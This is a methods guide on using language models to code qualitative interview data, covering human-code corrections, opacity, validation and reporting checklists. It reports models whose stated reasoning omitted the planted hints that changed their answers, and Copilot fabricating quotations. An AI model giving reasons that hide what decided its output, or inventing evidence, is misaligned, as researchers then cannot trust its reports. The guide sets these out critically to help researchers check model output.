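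A team can use the formulas and free software from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to estimate beforehand how many human codes it needs. If the outpatient team's error rates stayed the same, coding 400 segments per group by hand would narrow the weighted interval from about ±6 points to about ±3. The team may also gain some precision by keeping the probability the model gives each code, not just the final 1 or 0. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can make corrections more efficient, since a final code doesn't distinguish a near tie from a clear case.

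#### When the human codes are wrong

All these corrections move the result towards what the human coders would have found. If neither coder understands that "I let my prescriptions sit till the calves sold" describes a cost barrier, the corrected rural share will be too low.

Less experienced coders may even be less accurate than the model. In Hudde and Taflinger's *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions* (2026), two student assistants and several models coded 1,419 survey answers about dating supporters of the other political party. The best models matched the researchers' own codes more closely than the students did. Correcting those models with the students' codes could have made the results worse.

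*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a two-stage correction. Two coders code a random sample, and an expert decides the right code for a random part of it. The expert can review more of the segments where the coders disagree, but must also review some where they agree. The expert's codes correct the coders' codes, which then correct the model's. In the paper's tests, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the expert's codes alone, as long as the coders' codes contained useful information.

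The simulated datasets had 50,000 records, and people had coded about 5,000 of them. The outpatient team's coders have already settled their disagreements on all 200 segments, so the team can ask someone who knows rural life to check the rural ones.

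## What can be made transparent, and what to report

The outpatient team can estimate how often its model is wrong but can't say exactly why the model gave a particular segment a 1. A reviewer might object that nobody should publish an analysis that can't be inspected. That objection covers several problems, and the team can solve some of them completely.

### What is hidden, and from whom

| What is hidden | Example | What the team can do |
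|---|---|---|
| How the model arrives at a code | Why "I let my prescriptions sit till the calves sold" got a 0 | Test which changes to the text change the code |
| What the model learned from | Whether its training text included many rural patients | Read the provider's documentation, which may not say |
| What a product adds to the prompt | Hidden instructions in a chat window or analysis software | Use a script |
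| What the researchers did but did not record | Earlier prompts, or a second model that the team tried and dropped | Keep a record and publish it |

*LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) recommends reading a model's system card, in which the provider describes the training data, safeguards and known weaknesses. The cards vary a lot in detail, and some models have none. Downloading a model to run locally doesn't usually give researchers access to its training text either. This matters most when they test a model on a public dataset. If the training text included the dataset's human codes, the model may reproduce some of them from its training. This risk is much lower with private interviews that the team has coded itself.

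Missing records are a very common problem and the easiest to fix. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* examined 75 studies published up to May 2025. Of these, 56 reported no settings, and 34 did not make clear whether the researchers had used an API, a chat window or a local model. Prompts appeared in full or in part in 61 percent of the studies, while 13 percent gave no details about them. Almost all the studies (97 percent) included some human check of the output, but many did not report enough for readers to tell how the model had produced it.

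### What the model's reasons can show

Researchers usually address the model's opacity by asking it for a reason with every code. These reasons work well for finding faults in a codebook. The outpatient team's model wrote that a patient whose pay was docked had a scheduling problem, which led the team to a gap in its definition. The team could confirm the gap by changing the definition and rerunning the prompt, so the reason didn't have to describe how the model worked.

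A team that presents the model's stated reasons for its codes to readers as explanations would have to show that the facts in each reason are correct and that those facts led to the code.

In *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, Lin and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4 and a small Llama 3 model code whether newspaper articles mentioned police at an event and explain their answers step by step. They then checked the explanations for 100 articles for factual errors. They found none in GPT-4's explanations, but Llama 3 sometimes inferred too much. For example, one article described the controversial politician David Duke taking his seat in the Louisiana legislature. Llama 3 inferred that police would probably attend such an event and coded them as present, although the article didn't mention them.

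Llama 3's faulty reasons are useful because they suggest adding a rule that the article has to mention police. GPT-4's perfect score is harder to interpret. In a separate test of the same task, GPT-4's step-by-step answers matched the existing human codes for only 85 percent of articles. If the 100 articles were typical, GPT-4 gave about 15 of them a code that differed from the human one, with a reason that contained no factual error. Some of those human codes may have been wrong. But a model can also get every fact right and still misapply the rule. For example, "The patient says that gas is expensive and the drive is long" may be true, but it doesn't justify a code that requires a missed visit.

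Correct facts in a model's explanation also don't show what led to the code. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. These percentages don't carry over to qualitative coding, because exam questions with planted hints are very different from interviews. Newer models may also do better or worse.

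The reason a model gives for choosing a category is unlikely to include influences such as the order of the categories in the prompt or the speaker's dialect. If a dialect leads the model to code a statement as anger, its stated reason may instead quote an angry-sounding phrase. That will probably convince a reader who hasn't seen the same statement in another dialect.

The outpatient team can test a reason by changing the words it relies on. For example, one patient said, "They wanted ninety dollars for the follow-up, so I never booked it." If the model gives the price as its reason for coding this segment 1, the team can replace "ninety dollars" with "a urine sample" and run it again. The code should change to 0. If it stays at 1, the price did not decide the code, even though the model gave it as the reason. After testing a few dozen segments this way, the team can publish how often the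 code changed as expected. The paper should call the reasons "the model's stated reasons" and not "explanations".

Lin and Zhang also looked at the probability GPT-4 assigned to each code, which some APIs provide. It was above 95 percent for most articles, and they recommend a closer look at the rest. The probability indicates how close the decision was but doesn't explain it. It is also less informative when the prompt asks for the reason before the code. The code then follows an argument for it, so its probability may be close to 1 even if another run would produce a different argument and code.

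### Quotations that nobody said

Researchers can also ask the model to quote the words that support each code. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) used Microsoft 365 Copilot to extract information from workshop discussions, with verbatim quotations as evidence. The researchers compared Copilot's output with an independent human analysis for two of the five groups. The analyses largely overlapped, and the researchers then used Copilot for the remaining three groups.

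Such quotations are evidence only if someone checks them. In an experiment by Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, Copilot fabricated many quotations. Coding one short segment at a time should reduce the risk, but counts of how often models still invent quotations under this approach are hard to find, particularly for models from 2026.

Slightly changing a quotation can matter as much as inventing one. The rural patient said, "I'd have to drop a visit." If the model quotes her as saying "I had to drop a visit", the quotation presents a hypothetical as something that happened, and it supports the wrong code.

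The script can search the original segment for each quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters, and flag any it can't find. A safer method is to number the sentences in each segment and have the model return only a number, which the script uses to copy the sentence from the transcript. This prevents invented quotations, though the model can still pick the wrong sentence. A person should also read the surrounding words, because "Parking there is a rip-off" looks like better evidence without "but I go every month".

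### Does opacity disqualify the method?

Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) argue in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* that companies keep their training data and the workings of their models secret, that researchers can't follow how a model produces its output, and that most studies omit details such as the prompts. In their view, even full documentation would not make the results sufficiently valid, because commercial models are closed and change quickly. They also doubt that the models save time, since researchers have to look for missing codes as well as wrong ones. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* similarly warns management researchers that adopting the models uncritically carries "unacceptable epistemic risks", mainly because it considers the interpretation of meaning a human capability.

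The poor documentation that Teixeira and colleagues describe is a reason to keep better records, not to give up the method. Using local models and dated versions reduces the problem of models changing rapidly. The argument about time is stronger than it first appears. A team that wants to estimate a share only has to check a random sample of the codes. But for the comparison between urban and rural patients, the model saved each coder less than three hours, and writing and testing the prompt could easily take longer.

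That leaves the model's inner workings, which can't be fully explained. There is good evidence that human coders can't fully explain their judgements either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Coders also follow rules they have never written down. Deductive researchers therefore compare a coder's codes with another person's instead of relying on the coder's account of a decision, and they can do the same with a model's codes.

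The comparison also fails because a human coder can tell the team that the codebook lacks a code, while a model that returns only a 1 or a 0 can't. Several human coders also make somewhat different mistakes, whereas a single model can repeat the same mistake throughout the data, as happened with the rural patients' complaints about fuel.

Human errors are also easier to anticipate. Anyone can guess that a tired student will overlook things late in the day, but few people would have expected GPT-3.5 to report hashtags in tweets that had none. Good results on ordinary segments are therefore weaker evidence of how a model will code unusual ones than they would be for a person. But a team can give a model the same segment 50 times, changing one word each time. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the earlier versions.

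The opacity of these tools seems to rule them out for work such as reflexive analysis, where readers have to follow the researcher's thinking to accept the result. They can still be used for codes that other people can check, but their opacity makes more testing necessary.

### Validity, reliability, replicability and transparency

Lin and Zhang treat validity, reliability, replicability and transparency as separate requirements. Codes are valid if they match those of experts, and reliable if the same prompt and settings keep producing them. A study is replicable if other researchers can obtain its results with the same data and method. It is transparent if readers can see how the coding decisions were made.

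Their tests of GPT-4 on protest reports show why one figure can't cover everything:

| | Police present or not | Size of the protest, in six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with human codes | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Consistency over 25 runs | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The last row is an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the codes vary between articles but barely between runs. GPT-4 coded police presence very consistently, but its F1 was only 0.63, so it must have made many of the same errors in every run.

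Replication can fail even if the codes are valid and reliable. The provider may retire the model, or the researcher may have used a chat service that remembers earlier conversations, so nobody else can start from the same point. A fully transparent study can also be wrong. If the outpatient team published all its prompts and outputs, other people could discover the false positives among rural patients, but the gap between the groups would still be misleading until someone corrected it.

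### What to record and publish

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work. The outpatient team could keep a file with one line for each change to the prompt, giving the date, the reason and the effect on the development sample, since few people could reconstruct these details a year later.

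| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, full version name, interface, and dates of the first and last calls |
| Prompts | The complete final text, plus each earlier version and the reason for changing it |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort and output limit, or a note that the model did not accept them |
| Raw outputs | Every answer as the model returned it, including invalid answers and repeated runs |
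| Validation | For each code and each group: the number of segments coded 1 by both sides, by people only, by the model only and by neither |
| Human changes | Who reviewed which codes, whether they saw the model's code first, and how many codes they changed in each direction |
| Dropped configurations | The models, prompts and codes that the team tried and gave up, with their results |

The four counts for each code take little space, and readers can use them to calculate any measure they prefer, from kappa to recall.

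Researchers who don't write scripts can keep much of this record with QualAnalyzer, a free browser extension for Google Workspace. It sends each segment to the model separately and saves the prompt, input and output. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, Lu and Rodriguez-Ramirez (2026) tried it on essay scoring and on deductive coding of interview transcripts. They call the goal process auditability, meaning that other people can trace what went into the model and what came out. Readers can use the record to check whether the team used the prompt it describes, but not to learn how the model chose a code.

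Raw outputs can expose participants, because the model's reasons often repeat their words. Lin and Zhang recommend sharing outputs where possible after removing sensitive information. The outpatient team could publish a table that gives each segment a random number and lists the patient's group, the human code and the model's code. They could keep the reasons in a restricted archive.

Researchers will probably be most tempted to leave out the configurations they dropped. The outpatient team's paper should contain something like this: "Our first prompt reached a precision of 0.57 on 200 segments, below our target of 0.70. Eleven of its 12 false positives came from rural patients. We clarified the rule about complaints and tested the new prompt on 200 new segments." Readers then know which error to look for in the final results.

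Preregistration, which means filing a dated plan before seeing the results, helps readers trust that this account is complete. It is especially useful here because researchers can produce false differences by choosing among models and prompts, as Baumann and colleagues showed. The team should register the finished prompt, the model, the accuracy targets, the comparison between groups and the correction method before it looks at the validation results. It can't register the prompt at the start of the project because the prompt will change during work on the development sample. If a test fails, the team should register the revised prompt before it opens the new sample.

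### Reporting guidelines and journal policies

COREQ, the standard checklist for interview studies, dates from 2007. As Fehring, Frings and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, its only relevant item is the name of the software that managed the data, so a researcher could satisfy it by writing "ChatGPT". They planned to complete an extension for language models, COREQ+LLM, by December 2025. In June 2026, the same group's scoping review still described the need for such guidelines as urgent.

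Other checklists and guidelines already call for fuller reporting. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science in which researchers report each use of a model separately where necessary. The completed GUIDE-LLM checklist in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes an item on how much of the work was automated and who supervised it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to state in the paper itself, not just in a supplement, what they used the model for.

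*Depth and Autonomy* (2025) offers a scoring form that could also help reviewers. A study gets one point for naming its model as "GPT", two for "GPT-4o-mini", and three for a full release name such as "gpt-4-1106-preview". The form also distinguishes between studies that compared the model with people and studies that only used other models to evaluate its output.

Journals differ in what they allow. The management journal *Administrative Science Quarterly* (ASQ, 2026) considers that using AI to code text into deductively derived categories "may make sense", but that using it to interpret data inductively undermines theorizing. It now asks authors to disclose AI use. *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* (OBHDP) seems more permissive. Its *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing* lists coding among the tasks AI can speed up, and calls for AI's suggestions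 to be independently verified. JMIR Publications, which publishes health journals, wants authors to name their AI tools in the methods section and treat them as rigorously as any other research instrument, according to *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026).

Organization Science's *Data and Methods Transparency* applies to papers submitted since August 2025. Its one sentence on AI only requires authors to disclose that they used it. The journal's general rules also require them to disclose any changes to the research plan and any studies they left out, with the reason. Dropped prompts and models would fit under these rules, although the policy doesn't mention them. The journal encourages preregistration but doesn't require it. In October 2026, it published an editorial, *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI* (Murray, 2026).

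A general disclosure statement is unlikely to satisfy a skeptical reader. In *Is it Okay to Use Generative AI in Sociological Research?* (Stuhler, Stoltz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of sociologists, 82.2 percent supported mandatory statements on AI use, but only 22 percent trusted them. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 74 percent of surveyed researchers were unsure when to disclose AI use, which led Oxford University Press to update its guidelines. A complete prompt and a table of errors give readers something to check, unlike a statement such as "We used ChatGPT to assist with coding."

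### Judging a finished study

Some omissions matter much more than others. Authors can usually supply a missing setting when a reviewer asks for it. If nobody has independently coded a sample by hand, however, the reviewer can't tell whether the codes are right and should ask for such a sample before considering the findings. A reviewer can go through a finished study with these questions:

1. Do the codes have right and wrong answers that another trained coder could recognise?
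2. Did the participants' consent cover the service that processed their words?
3. Does the paper give the full model version, the dates, the settings and the complete prompt?
4. Did people code a validation sample without seeing the model's codes, and did the authors keep that sample out of prompt development?
5. Do the authors report precision and recall for each code, and how many positives these figures rest on?
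6. If the study compares groups, did the authors check the model's errors in each group and correct the result?
7. Did they repeat the coding and report how many of the positive codes changed?
8. Did someone check every published quotation against the transcript?
9. Do the authors report what they tried and dropped, and did they settle on a model and prompt before they compared the groups?
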